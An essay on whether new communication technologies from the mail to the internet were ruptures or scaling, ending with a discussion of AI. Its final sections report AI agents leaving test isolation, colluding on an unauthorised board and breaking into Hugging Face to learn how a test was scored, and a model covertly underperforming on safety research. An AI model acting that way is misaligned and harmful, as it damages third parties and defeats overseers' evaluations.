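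Congress cut letter postage in 1845 and again in 1851, when three cents, paid in advance, became enough to send a letter almost anywhere in the country. Henkin thinks the mail became part of ordinary life around then. He accepts that railways and steamboats helped, but he gives lower postage a large part of the credit. John's and Henkin's accounts of the postal system do not contradict each other on the facts, but John dates the great change before 1835 because he follows the newspapers in the mail, while Henkin dates it after 1845 because he follows the letters.

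### Counting use instead of inventions

The British historian David Edgerton gives a methodological reason. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he complains that historians date a technology by its invention, although most people first use it decades later and keep using older technologies alongside it. The German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, for example, took more than half a million horses. Like Fogel, he warns that wide use does not prove importance.

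Applied to communication, this approach emphasises the mail. Tworek and John write that by almost any measure the mail remained the main long-distance medium for almost everyone, including the managers of the Ford Motor Company, until the 1990s. *Mass Media and Historical Change*, a history of the media since 1400 that takes Germany as its example, likewise concentrates on distribution, use and impact more than on the machines.

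Counting use is a good way to find out when a change reached most people, but it can easily miss a new power that only a few users gained, because a telegram that sends a ship to another port counts the same as a birthday card. Historians who count use don't always find continuity either. Henkin, for example, finds a transformation.

Hamill's (2010) study of the telegraph to India and the telephone in Britain before the First World War suggests why historians can disagree about the same network. New networks grew out of existing social and business ties. At first, people used them to communicate more with those they already knew, and new practices developed only in the longer run. A historian who studies only a network's first twenty years will therefore see continuity that may not be apparent over sixty.

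### Did the telegraph make reporters neutral?

Some claims of a break fail because a historian has credited a machine or a newspaper with something it did not do. Schudson's *Toward a Troubleshooting Manual for Journalism History* (1997) lists several such errors. He writes that people study the media because they think the media are important, and then assume that importance when they ought to prove it. A standard American textbook, by Michael and Edwin Emery, credited the Federalist papers, a series of newspaper essays, with winning the fight for the Constitution. The essays were meant to persuade New Yorkers to elect delegates who supported it, but voters elected 46 opponents and 19 supporters, and the state ratified only after ten others had.

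Schudson's best case concerns the telegraph, which he doubts made American reporting neutral. Historians had long believed it did, because telegrams had to be brief and the news agencies had customers in both parties. Donald Shaw's study of Wisconsin newspapers seemed to confirm this. Between the presidential campaigns of 1880 and 1884, the share of campaign stories that came by wire rose from 47 to 89 percent, and bias fell sharply. But Schudson noticed that the share had already risen from zero to 47 percent between 1852 and 1880, while bias had increased slightly. He suspects that 1884 was an odd year, because several leading Republican papers refused to support the party's candidate, James G. Blaine.

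He also rechecked Baldasty's figures on political news. Politics fell from about half the news space in Baldasty's sample from before the Civil War to about a fifth in the big-city papers of the 1890s, but the papers had grown so much that seven of the eight from 1897 printed more political news in a week than any of the five from 1831.

Schudson's warnings rule out bad evidence for a break, but they don't provide evidence of continuity. He attributes the eventual decline in partisanship to reforms that weakened the parties and to reporters' rising status, and a change with those causes could still be a change in kind.

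### Habits that favour continuity

Any one event looks smaller in a history that covers a longer period. Behringer's covers five centuries, and railways replaced coaches in twenty years near the middle.

Historians also tend to place the turning point in the period they know best. Behringer, a historian of early modern Europe, puts it in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. John, who works on the early United States, puts it between 1792 and 1835, and Henkin, whose book is about the mid-nineteenth century, puts it there. This may simply be because people choose to study periods they think important. But someone will always be working on an earlier period, so the search for origins keeps moving backwards.

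The internet gave historians of older media a new audience. Arndt wondered whether it had taken the internet and the mobile phone to make scholars see how much early modern communication had changed. In *Neuere Publikationen zur Kommunikationsgeschichte der Frühen Neuzeit*, an introduction to a set of reviews from 2004, Lotz-Heumann and Zaunstöck are certain that the internet explains the surge of interest. They quote Behringer's call for an "archaeology of cyberspace in the archive", and they worry that the term "communication" has become so broad that scholars can apply it to almost any project. When people are excited about computers, historians who want readers have a reason to say that similar changes happened earlier, in the period they study. Some also write to correct the excitement, as John did when he introduced a special issue of the *Business History Review* by saying that talk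 of an "information age" badly needed historical perspective.

A serious objection to continuity is that it is a prejudice. Castells began a chapter of *The Rise of the Network Society* (1996) by quoting the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who wrote that gradualism "was never read from the rocks". Gould thought gradualism was a cultural bias that came partly from nineteenth-century liberals' response to a world in revolution. He saw the history of life as long stable periods separated by rare, rapid changes, and Castells thought the late twentieth century was a similar period of rare, rapid change.

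Fossil evidence cannot show whether the telegraph was a rupture, and Gould's argument would apply equally to a prejudice in favour of sudden change. But his warning has some force where records are sparse. When figures exist only for every 50 or 100 years, as they do for early book production, a sudden jump between two of them cannot be distinguished from steady growth.

### Habits that favour a break

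The opposite habit is to write history one invention at a time, as the textbook *Revolutions in Communication* (2025) does. Its first part covers printing, which "gave way" as other technologies developed, and its second covers photography, cinema and advertising. A book organized this way has a new beginning in every part and no obvious place for the mail, which no one invented on a particular day. Inventions also leave better evidence. A patent has a date and newspapers report a first public demonstration, but no single event marked when the typical American began to expect a letter.

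Historians who start from the present and look for its ancestors make a related mistake. According to Richard John's article *Debating New Media* (2023), many writers trace Victorian networks backwards from radio, the personal computer or the internet. He prefers to describe them in relation to the issues of their own day. Looking for ancestors can make the telegraph look more like a beginning than it did at the time, and make the internet look less new.

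Definitions can also determine where a history begins. Balbi and John, in *Telecommunications networks from the optical telegraph to the mobile telephone*, define a telecommunications network as one that sends signals, which leaves out the mail. The definition is sensible for their purpose, but a history that adopts it has to begin with the telegraph, even though John himself thinks that the post was the revolution in communication.

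### From Hamburg to Augsburg

Travel times for a single journey can support either continuity or rupture. Behringer gives the time from Hamburg to Augsburg as 30 days in 1500, 11 in 1615, 6 in 1695 and 5 in 1800, and compares these with a two-hour flight in 2000. He gives no time for the railway, but the cities are about 360 miles apart in a straight line. At the 28 miles an hour that Leunig found for British trains in 1910, the journey would have taken about 13 hours.

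| Period | Journey time | Hours saved per year | Times faster | Gain in speed, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1615 | 30 days to 11 days | 4.0 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1615–1695 | 11 days to 6 days | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1695–1800 | 6 days to 5 days | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 1500–1800 | 30 days to 5 days | 2.0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 1800–1910 (train at British speed) | 5 days to 13 hours | 1.0 | 9 | 2.0 |
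| 1800–2000 | 5 days to 2 hours | 0.6 | 60 | 2.1 |

Behringer points out that the post saved more hours than the railway or the aeroplane did. But in percentage terms, speed grew more than three times as fast after 1800 as before.

The choice also determines whether AI Impacts' method would find a jump. If the trend before 1800 was a steady saving of two hours a year, saving the 107 hours that the train saved should have taken 54 years. It took 110, so there was no jump. If the trend was steady growth of 0.6 percent a year, a ninefold gain should have taken about 370 years, so the train of 1910 was about 260 years ahead of the trend.

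Percentages are the better measure here. If a coach had kept saving two hours a year after 1800, its journey to Augsburg would have taken no time by 1860. Behringer admits that such calculations can look absurd, since nobody can shorten a journey forever, but he still finds the absolute figures impressive.

The choice of starting date also matters. A historian who compares 1695 with 1910 sees a century of near-stagnation and then a leap, but one who starts in 1500 also sees an earlier leap, possibly sharper than the table suggests. Arndt reports that a sixteenth-century relay could cross Germany in five days if everything went well, compared with about 30 days by ordinary means. On that comparison, nearly all the gain before the railway came at once, when the relay was introduced, and the post looks more like a rupture than the start of a long improvement.

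Between 1754 and 1776, better roads and new coaches cut the coach time from London to Edinburgh from ten days to four, an average saving of six and a half hours a year. A historian of eighteenth-century Britain therefore sees rapid progress just before the railway, in the same decades when the Hamburg route was hardly improving.

### How common is the continuity view?

Many historians argue for a break. Elizabeth Eisenstein, in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), argued that print gave scholars in different cities identical copies of a text, so they could compare notes and correct each new edition, whereas every scribe added new mistakes. If she is right, more scribes could not have had the same effect. Behringer objects that many of the features she and others credit to print already existed in manuscript book production, and that modern Europe had many other causes.

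Two others, Beniger and Stephen Kern, place the break in the nineteenth century. Beniger calls it a revolution in control. After a fatal head-on collision on a Massachusetts line in 1841, the company had to work out who was responsible for each train at each moment, and Beniger argues that the modern office grew out of problems like this. Kern's *The Culture of Time and Space, 1880–1918* (1983) connects the telephone, wireless, the cinema and the bicycle with new ideas of time and distance in physics, painting and the novel. The telegraph chapter in Czitrom's *Media and the American Mind* (1982) dates the "birth of modern communication" to 1838–1900. Howe and Osterhammel also place the break in the nineteenth century.

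Historians who favour continuity often write as if they were in the minority. Henkin describes the conventional history of communications as a series of disruptive, technology-driven gains in speed, and Wosh complained that his fellow archivists assumed electronic records were unprecedented. This is only weak evidence against the idea that continuity is the profession's default view, because scholars often exaggerate the orthodoxy they are attacking. We can safely say that many historians find continuity, but we would need a count to say that most do, and a list of well-known books is not a representative sample.

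Counting the historians on each side would be difficult, because the same person can be on both. Marvin (1988), in *When Old Technologies Were New*, calls the telegraph as significant a break with the past as printing, then describes the computer as merely an instantaneous telegraph "with a prodigious memory". Beniger similarly considered the microprocessor the latest stage of a change that had begun with the railways.

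## Is the internet a change in kind by these tests?

The internet is mostly a case of scaling in its speed and the form of its network. It looks more like a change in kind in who can publish and what people can do with stored information, although the changes in storage are due at least as much to the computer.

The best-known case for a new era is Manuel Castells's *The Rise of the Network Society*, which ranks the revolution in information technology as at least as major an event as the industrial revolution of the eighteenth century. Castells dates the breakthroughs to the 1960s and 1970s, and the beginnings of the new system to the 1970s. For him the novelty is a loop in which people use information technology to produce knowledge, then use that knowledge to build better information technology. He doesn't claim that knowledge itself was newly important, since industry had depended on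 science since about 1850.

A similar loop existed in the nineteenth century. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and railways carried the rails for the next line. But a steam engine could not help design a better steam engine, whereas engineers design microprocessors on computers. Castells's argument from the loop is therefore stronger than his argument from speed, which is that the new technologies spread around the world in less than two decades, between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s. Faster spread is scaling, and in 1995 fewer than one person in a hundred used the internet. Castells himself insists that large areas were still "switched off".

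Wenzlhuemer accepts only part of Castells's claim. He argues that networks and fast long-distance messages are old, so in those respects the late twentieth century brought only quantitative progress. He counts as new the ability to digitize many kinds of information and then alter, copy and send it, and the ability to call up information at any time from any connected place.

### Speed and network form

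The internet did little to speed up short messages. According to AI Impacts, a signal travels at about 70 percent of the speed of light in an optical fibre and about 80 percent in a good electric cable. It therefore takes about 27 thousandths of a second to cover the roughly 5,600 kilometres between London and New York by fibre, and 23 by copper. Telegrams took much longer, mainly because clerks had to handle them, but the telephone had removed the need for clerks long before the internet. The internet therefore could not have produced anything like the jump in speed that AI Impacts found for the Atlantic cable of 1858.

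Capacity grew enormously, but without a clear break. AI Impacts found no jump in the capacity of Atlantic cables between 1956 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of ordinary progress. Growth did speed up from 1996 to 2001, when the public was coming online, but capacity then stagnated for about fifteen years. AI Impacts suspects this was because telephone and cable companies had overinvested during the dot-com boom. One reading of the data gives a 27-year jump for optical fibre, but this may come from gaps in the record. The best copper systems of the 1970s were probably within a factor of two of the first fibres, which is about six years of ordinary progress.

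Steady growth can still pass a threshold, as it did with aeroplanes. At the speed of the 1858 Atlantic cable, a three-minute song saved as a three-megabyte file would take about ten years to send. A modern connection delivers it in a second or so, but the capacity figures don't show when sending songs became practical.

The network form is also old if "network" just means points joined by links, since the post was one. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler makes a narrower and better claim in *Wealth of Networks*. Newspapers and broadcasters sent identical copies from a few centres. Their audiences could not reply nearly as prominently through the same channel, or use it to talk to each other. They had letters and telephones, but these reached one person at a time or a small local circle. On the internet, messages can go in any direction between any two points.

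The internet, which has nobody at its centre, is a different form from the newspaper of 1925. It differs less from the American press of 1835, when editors exchanged papers with nobody at the centre, though only people with a press could take part.

### Who can publish?

James Gordon Bennett started the *New York Herald* in 1835 with $500. According to Benkler, starting a similar paper cost $5,000 to $10,000 by 1840 and about $100,000 by 1850, or $2.4 million in 2005 money. The cost rose by about 42 percent a year from 1835 to 1850. Charles Dana's estimate for 1830 was already $10,000, though, so Bennett probably started unusually cheaply. Benkler argues that the internet has practically eliminated cost as a barrier to speaking to people outside one's own circle.

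The internet made it cheaper to reach a mass public. That is scaling for someone who could already pay, as Lord Beaverbrook could in 1918 with £2 million to spend. For almost everybody else, the internet brought a new capability. A Preston mill worker in 1900 could write a letter to the editor, but the editor decided whether anyone saw it. Cheaper presses would have let more people become publishers, but they would still have had to print and deliver every copy. It is hard to see how any number of presses could have let most adults address strangers in other countries on the same day.

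This openness may not last. Early American radio was also open at first. Benkler reports that the Department of Commerce issued the first five broadcasting licences in November 1921 and another 453 within eight months. Universities, churches, unions and department stores went on the air, much as organisations of all kinds set up websites in the mid-1990s. By the end of 1922, 74 colleges and universities were running stations. But the department, under Herbert Hoover, barred amateurs from broadcasting music, news or speeches, and reserved a better wavelength for powerful stations that did not play records. In 1925 it stopped issuing licences, and commercial firms bought out some of the religious and educational stations. By 1926 the industry was moving towards a few national networks funded by advertising.

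The web has already stayed open for much longer than radio did. Radio stations on the same wavelength interfere with each other, which gave officials a reason to ration licences, but websites don't have this problem. In 2006 Benkler expected the new public sphere to have no obvious points of control. That now looks too hopeful, because most people publish through a few large companies. Charlton (2013), in *The good and bad history lessons of social media*, made this objection early. Customers could break a coffee house's rules at some risk, but nobody could post a 141-character tweet when Twitter's limit was 140. The companies also decide whether users can vote a post down, and can monitor everything users write.

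This weakens the claim that ordinary people have taken control of the press, but not the claim that they can publish. Northcliffe chose what his papers printed, whereas the owner of a social network mostly sets the rules for what other people write and affects how many people see it.

### Copying, storing and searching

The telegraph let a message travel without anyone carrying it, but only if the message was short and simple enough for a clerk to encode. Sound and pictures needed other machines, such as the phonograph and the camera. Castells emphasizes the digital form because it gives text, sound and images a common language, so one system can store, process and send them all.

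Copying also became cheap. Every extra copy of a newspaper required paper, but sending a digital text to another reader uses almost no resources.

Access on demand is the weaker of Wenzlhuemer's two novelties, because it already existed at a price. Preston's free library let readers choose among many newspapers. A rich man in London could have wired a question to an agent in New York, who would have looked up the answer in a library and wired it back. The internet makes this cheaper and quicker for a ten-word fact, but the old methods would not have worked for a film or for a document the reader cannot describe in advance.

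Searching and altering information is a stronger case. Ryan Cordell's program finds reprinted newspaper texts by comparing pages, without being told which texts to look for. Comparing every page in a million-page collection with every other takes about 500 billion comparisons. At a minute each, that is about four million years of office work for one clerk, though a clever indexing system would cut it a great deal. In principle, enough clerks could do it, just as enough wagons could have hauled grain from the farms where Fogel had to give up his calculation. Hardly anything counts as a rupture if "no amount of the old means" allows for four million clerks working for a year, but this kind of search does count if the test has a practical limit.

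The change came from the computer, however, and Cordell could have run the program offline. The internet lets people in other countries use the results, correct them and pass them on. The nearest Victorian equivalent is probably the *Oxford English Dictionary*, whose editors collected quotations from volunteers by post. Unlike contributors to an online encyclopedia, those volunteers could not see or change one another's work as it grew.

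The internet also looks like a change in kind on the test of whether people could go back. The mail survived the telegraph and the telephone, but email took over much of its work. Print is being replaced more slowly. The *Journal of British Studies* stopped printing on paper after its October 2024 issue, as Durbach, Proctor and colleagues note in *The End of Print*.

### The "Victorian internet"

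In *The Victorian Internet* (1998), Tom Standage, a journalist at *The Economist*, thought the telegraph was a bigger break than the internet. On the speed of a short message, he is clearly right. He also found that people had talked about the telegraph in much the same way as the internet. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, agrees. He wrote in a mailing-list message, *Early Internet history* (Cerf, 2018), that replacing "telegraph" with "internet" gives the same hype as in 1995–2000.

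Similar hype is weak evidence of a similar technology. Lombana, in *Book review*, complains that Standage mostly avoids comparing the effects of the telegraph and the internet, and leaves readers to infer the likeness from their shared vocabulary. When the book came out, Times Higher Education's *19th-century cyberspace* (1998) observed that histories of this kind are comforting because they imply that nothing is really new.

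The shared vocabulary is a problem for historians too. The historian Glen O'Hara pointed out in 2010 that the internet had shaped how historians described the telegraph, so they may have read part of the likeness back into the nineteenth century. This objection applies to Wenzlhuemer's work of the same year, which introduces the telegraph through Castells and uses Castells's term "space of flows" for the world the cables created. Michael Mann, another contributor to the volume Wenzlhuemer edited, called his article on telephones in British India between 1883 and 1933 "The Deep Digital Divide", although those telephones were not digital.

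Using a modern word for an older system does not make a comparison false. The Taxis post did have relays and fixed times in 1505. But it is safer to compare things that people at the time recorded for their own purposes, such as prices and customers. By these measures the telegraph was very unlike the internet, because a cartel controlled most of the long-distance cables and few people could afford to use them. The telegraph also gave people no way to leave a document for strangers to find. Like the telegraph before it, though, the internet can send a message ahead of any person or parcel.

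### Was the mass newspaper the exception?

Standage's *Writing on the Wall* (2013) makes a different argument that does not depend on the telegraph. He defines social media as media that people get from one another and pass on through their social connections. By this definition, social media are about 2,000 years old and include letters in ancient Rome, pamphlets and coffee houses. A passage quoted in Berkun's *Book Review* describes the age of centralized mass media as a "one-hundred-and-fifty-year hiatus".

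Other writers think the exception lasted longer. According to SHARP's *Jeff Jarvis, The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2024), the literary scholars Lars Ole Sauerberg, Marianne Børch and Thomas Pettitt coined the term "Gutenberg parenthesis" for the five centuries of print. In their view, print made texts fixed and one-way, and the internet is bringing back older habits of sharing and reworking them. Nieman Lab's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2010) describes the change as a slow return to conversation and gossip. Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor who took up the idea in 2023, also identifies a shorter "Mass Parenthesis". He welcomes the end of mass media but not of print.

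If these writers are right, the internet restored something older, and the rupture was what it replaced. The evidence on newspapers fits this better than the evidence on print. The roundtable on the end of print by Durbach and colleagues includes the view that the first European presses were new only in the pace and scale of their output, which is scaling. The mass newspaper, by contrast, cost too much for most groups to own, and it let a single firm put the same text before a million people in a morning, which no number of coffee houses could have done.

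Even so, "hiatus" is too strong. People kept discussing the news throughout the age of mass newspapers, as they did in Preston's reading rooms. One-way communication was not new either, because governments had long used the pulpit. Most people who have ever read a newspaper probably lived in those 150 years, so it is odd to call their experience the exception, even if the period is short compared with 2,000 years.

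The dates are also imprecise. Jarvis's book *Hot Type* (2026) is about the Linotype, and New Books Network's *Jeff Jarvis, "Hot Type"* credits the machine with opening the "long century of mass media". keenon goes further in *Citizen Twain* and says American dailies were "limited to a 4,000 circulation" before it. In an interview with Print Power, Jarvis gives 4,000 as an average, and he credits steam presses and wood-pulp paper as well as the Linotype with raising it. Joseph Pulitzer's *New York World* passed 100,000 copies in 1884, two years before the *Tribune* installed its first Linotype.

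Pettitt seems aware of the story's appeal, and in *Media Dynamics and the Lessons of History* calls the parenthesis a "restoration topos", a stock pattern in which something lost comes back. The coffee house has not really come back, though. It held only as many people as it had seats, and they could see who was talking. A newspaper of 1925 could reach a million people, but they could answer in its pages only if the editor let them. Someone with an ordinary social network account can occasionally reach a million strangers in a day and get replies from thousands of them, who can also argue with one another. Taking part in the discussion and reaching a mass public are both old, but before the internet hardly anyone could do both at once.

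## Does the nineteenth-century case show that AI is not unprecedented?

People who doubt that AI is unprecedented often reason from cases like this one. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People who lived through earlier expansions of transport and communication thought they were seeing a rupture, but most of what changed was scaling.
2. AI resembles those expansions.
3. So AI is probably scaling too, however new it feels.

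This question matters because, as an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly points out, the belief that AI is unprecedented has already influenced investment and government policy.

### Were the earlier expansions mostly scaling?

The history of newspapers and railways largely supports the view that AI is not unprecedented. The number of newspaper titles and copies did not clearly jump when a new machine arrived, and even the highest estimate of what American railways were worth describes a larger economy of the same kind. The telegraph is an exception, because no number of steamers could have brought London's morning news to Buenos Aires within the hour. Three technologies are too few to give a reliable rate of rupture, and a rate of one in three would not reassure anyone worried about a fourth technology.

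Another part of the premise is that people mistook scaling for rupture. Suppose that three in ten new technologies are ruptures and that people hail every new technology as one. The chance that they are right about the next technology they hail is still three in ten. If they hailed every rupture but only half of the ordinary technologies, the chance would be nearly one in two. Past false alarms can therefore be a reason to ignore people's amazement at AI, but they can't make that amazement evidence that AI is ordinary.

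The statistician Cosma Shalizi reaches a similar conclusion about AI from the opposite premise. A "singularity" is a point at which technology changes so fast that human affairs can't go on as before. Shalizi's blog post *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), which he introduces as a "semi-crank pet notion", argues that the singularity has already happened. He identifies it with the industrial revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and says it was over by the end of 1918.

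Shalizi argues that the features people expect of a singularity had already appeared in the nineteenth century. They include unpredictable exponential growth in technology, a disorienting change in how people live, the end of old limits of space and time, and the fusion of people with machines. They also include huge, impersonal systems that process information and keep expanding, which Shalizi identifies with markets and bureaucracies.

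Some of the ticks are easier to accept than others. Litvine's work suggests that the "annihilation of space and time" was a stock phrase that few newspaper articles used, and faster trains did not free anyone from distance. The claim about markets and bureaucracies is more convincing, because by 1900 a farmer's income could depend on prices and freight rates that no single person had set.

If Shalizi is right, the first premise of the argument from precedent is false, because the nineteenth century was a rupture. AI would still have a precedent, but a frightening one. The R Street Institute asks whether AI might be less like a singularity and more like the First Industrial Revolution, but Shalizi considers the two the same thing.

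The political scientist Henry Farrell and Shalizi returned to the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They write that the singularity began two centuries ago and call AI another stage in the "Long Industrial Revolution". The singularity ended in 1918 in the 2010 version of the theory, but in this version it is still going on. This makes the theory harder to test, because any later invention can count as another stage. Behringer's single communications revolution has the same problem.

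### Is AI the same sort of thing as a library or a market?

Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, make the most developed argument that AI resembles older technologies. Large models are programs that learn the statistical patterns in enormous collections of text, images or video and use them to produce more. The four authors see such models as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

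They compare this with a market. A miller who buys wheat does not need to know about the weather, the railway rates or the farmers' debts, because the price sums them up, though it leaves out most of the detail. In their view a large model does something similar with written and visual culture, which is why it can condense an ornate essay into plain language or turn a simple argument into flowery metaphors.

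Farrell and Shalizi add an example from the historian William Cronon. A national grain market needed standard grades so buyers could trust a load they had not seen. The grades made honest trade easier, but the owners of Chicago's grain elevators mixed just enough good grain into their poor grain to sell all of it at the higher grade. Farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to simplify the world in much the same way, losing detail in ways that favour some people over others.

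Farrell and colleagues do not think this makes AI less important. They point out that print, markets and bureaucracies were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They also liken large models to writing. Writing looks like a rupture, because it let people consult someone who was absent or dead, which no amount of talking could do. So the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems that AI is a case of scaling.

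The literary scholar Ted Underwood adds some support from the recent history of AI. Progress over the past ten years came from models that learned to imitate vast collections of text and images, without anyone first discovering a core of intelligence from which particular skills would follow.

This account is good at explaining where the models get their abilities but less good at predicting what they can do. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that such models are least accurate in situations that are rare in their training data or entirely new, and that more data and computing power would not make them intelligent agents. They accepted that somebody might build an artificial agent one day, but thought existing systems were very far from it. Since then, companies have connected large models to tools and used them for tasks that last for days.

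### Scissors, paste and AI

Alex Wright makes a narrower comparison in the Columbia Journalism Review. American editors in the early nineteenth century filled their papers with pieces clipped from other papers, and AI systems now recombine other people's work on a much larger scale, often without consent or payment. Wright suggests that an AI-enabled newsroom may come to resemble a digital pastepot. He also thinks that copyright law, which is still based on the print economy, is poorly suited to mass copying.

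In both cases, copying spread before the law had decided whether it was theft. But under the exchange system, every editor who clipped also sent out a paper for others to clip, while the companies that train models on newspapers don't usually offer them anything comparable. There were also hundreds of exchange editors, who disagreed about politics, whereas a handful of companies now train the most widely used models. Farrell and colleagues note that distributors always want writers' work cheaply and writers always want cheap distribution, and they think centralised ownership of the models makes this old conflict worse.

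Wright asks who decides whether the recombined pieces are fit to publish. In 1856, the man who clipped the pieces made that decision, and he had at least read them.

### Will society absorb AI as slowly as it absorbed steam?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for continuity without tying AI to any one older invention. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean minor. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that it will transform the economy over decades. Inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them all take time, and each step can only go so fast.

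The history of the press partly supports the view that AI's effects will arrive slowly. Britain had no cheap mass newspapers until some forty years after the first steam press, but these papers spread fast once Parliament repealed the stamp duty. So if the obstacles to AI are rules and habits, its effects could stay small for a long time and then arrive quickly.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens replies that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and admits to wanting this too. That may explain why people share the essay, but it does not count against the argument. The opposing view also has an appeal, since people enjoy being told that they live at a turning point.

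By November 2026 the two had changed their position somewhat. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. They criticise both the heads of AI companies who expect a superintelligence to remove every obstacle and the people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed.

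For example, some people claim that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and others reply that clinical trials take years however quickly AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues think the reply is correct, but that people stop there too soon and could also ask whether trials can be made faster.

This kind of continuity concerns society more than machines. AI could be a new kind of thing and still have to wait for hospitals, courts and regulators to adapt. People who expect this continuity disagree with the heads of AI companies about whether AI must work through such institutions or can go around them. The history of the railways doesn't help answer that question, because people ran both the railways and the institutions that had to adapt to them.

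In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that AI both continues past revolutions and may break with them. Makrehchi likens its risks to those of nuclear technology, its effect on work to that of the Industrial Revolution, and its origins to the fifty-year run from personal computers to mobile phones. These comparisons are sensible, but they mean that "AI resembles past expansions" is several different claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

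### Carrying, making and deciding

Newspapers and railways carried what people had made, and people decided what to print and ship. The historian Yuval Noah Harari builds much of *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, on the difference between such technologies and AI. He argues that AI is the first technology that can produce ideas and make decisions by itself, which makes it a member of the network and not just a link between its members.

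Harari points out that in older networks, information could pass from one document to another only through a person. Under the exchange system, an editor had to read the incoming papers before anything in them could travel further. Computers can pass information to each other without a person. His main example is Facebook in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, where the company's algorithms promoted posts that stirred up hatred of the Rohingya minority. He thinks the algorithms were more like newspaper editors than printing presses, because they chose what millions of people saw.

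Machines acted on other machines before computers. From the 1870s, some American railways had signals that a passing train set to danger through an electric circuit in the rails, without a signalman. But each signal could do only the one thing its designer had planned.

Farrell and Shalizi make a better objection, that societies have long lived with systems that nobody directs. They argue that markets and bureaucracies, like AI, have no intentions, although people have often talked about them as if they did. The exchange system was a little like this. No editor decided that a recipe for starching shirts would become one of the most reprinted texts in the country, but an editor chose to print it each time it appeared. In Myanmar, people wrote the algorithms but did not choose the individual posts.

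They also doubt that AI can take over much official decision-making. Officials constantly weigh goals that have no common measure, as the US War Production Board did with military and civilian needs. A model can produce an answer, but no calculation shows that the answer is right. This is a reason for governments to keep making such decisions themselves, but they could still hand them over to AI.

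### A proof and a break-in

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge had guided the approach, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

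This is hard to reconcile with the view that models only give people access to what others already know, because nobody had known how to prove the result. Farrell and colleagues could answer that Claude learned its mathematics from generations of mathematicians, that they expected large models to help scientists find unexpected connections, and that Lean checked the proof as a referee would. All of that is true, but it would also be true of a human mathematician who learned from earlier work and sent a paper to a journal.

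It is harder to say whether the proof was a rupture. Mathematicians have always proved theorems, and nobody knows whether another fifty years of their work would have been enough to prove this one. If one looks only at the theorem, AI did an old thing sooner, but there is no nineteenth-century parallel for who or what worked it out. The same choice arises with the railway, which looks much newer when one compares vehicles than when one compares journeys.

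The proof is also the kind of work AI does best. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, though not whether the question was worth asking. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

The clearest example of AI acting without instructions comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test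 was scored.

The message board is a sort of newspaper exchange without editors. In the old system a person would still have opened each paper, however many editors had joined, so the incident looks like a change in organisation as well as in speed. A sceptic can reply that 700 hired burglars could have broken in and done the same damage, so only the arrangement was new. But somebody would have had to recruit the burglars, and they would have known that they were committing a crime.

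OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports a smaller case. On matched coding tasks, the company's model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research, and about 16 percent when it was described as research to make AI more capable. The model did not tell its users that it was doing worse. A steam press, by contrast, printed a radical paper as well as a Tory one, and only the printers could object to a paper's politics.

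People disagree about what causes such behaviour. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts very rapid progress in AI, told *The New York Times*, in an interview that *Prospect* quotes, that models had said things they "knew" were false. Farrell and colleagues hold that large models have no conception of truth and falsity. The argument from precedent does not depend on who is right, because a company or an army that uses such a system has to deal with its behaviour either way.

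### AI that helps to build AI

The other feature of AI that newspapers seem to lack is that it helps make its own successors. Researchers call the full version of this recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each AI designs a better one.

Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, compared the present stage of AI to using steam engines to build the next steam engines. According to *谷歌DeepMind高管*, an August 2026 Chinese news report by 鲍 (Bao), he told a conference in Berkeley that companies already use models to help design parts of other models. He said an AI that redesigned its whole architecture by itself was still a long way off technically but would probably arrive within the next few years. Two other researchers at the conference guessed 2027 or 2028. Sekhon also called self-improvement the central reason for the industry's spending, which AI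 revenue does not yet cover. Google was spending about $200 billion that year, and having to justify that sum gives him a reason to be optimistic.

Sekhon's comparison understates what is new about AI. Steam engines helped make other steam engines but not design them, whereas AI now does some of the work of designing AI systems.

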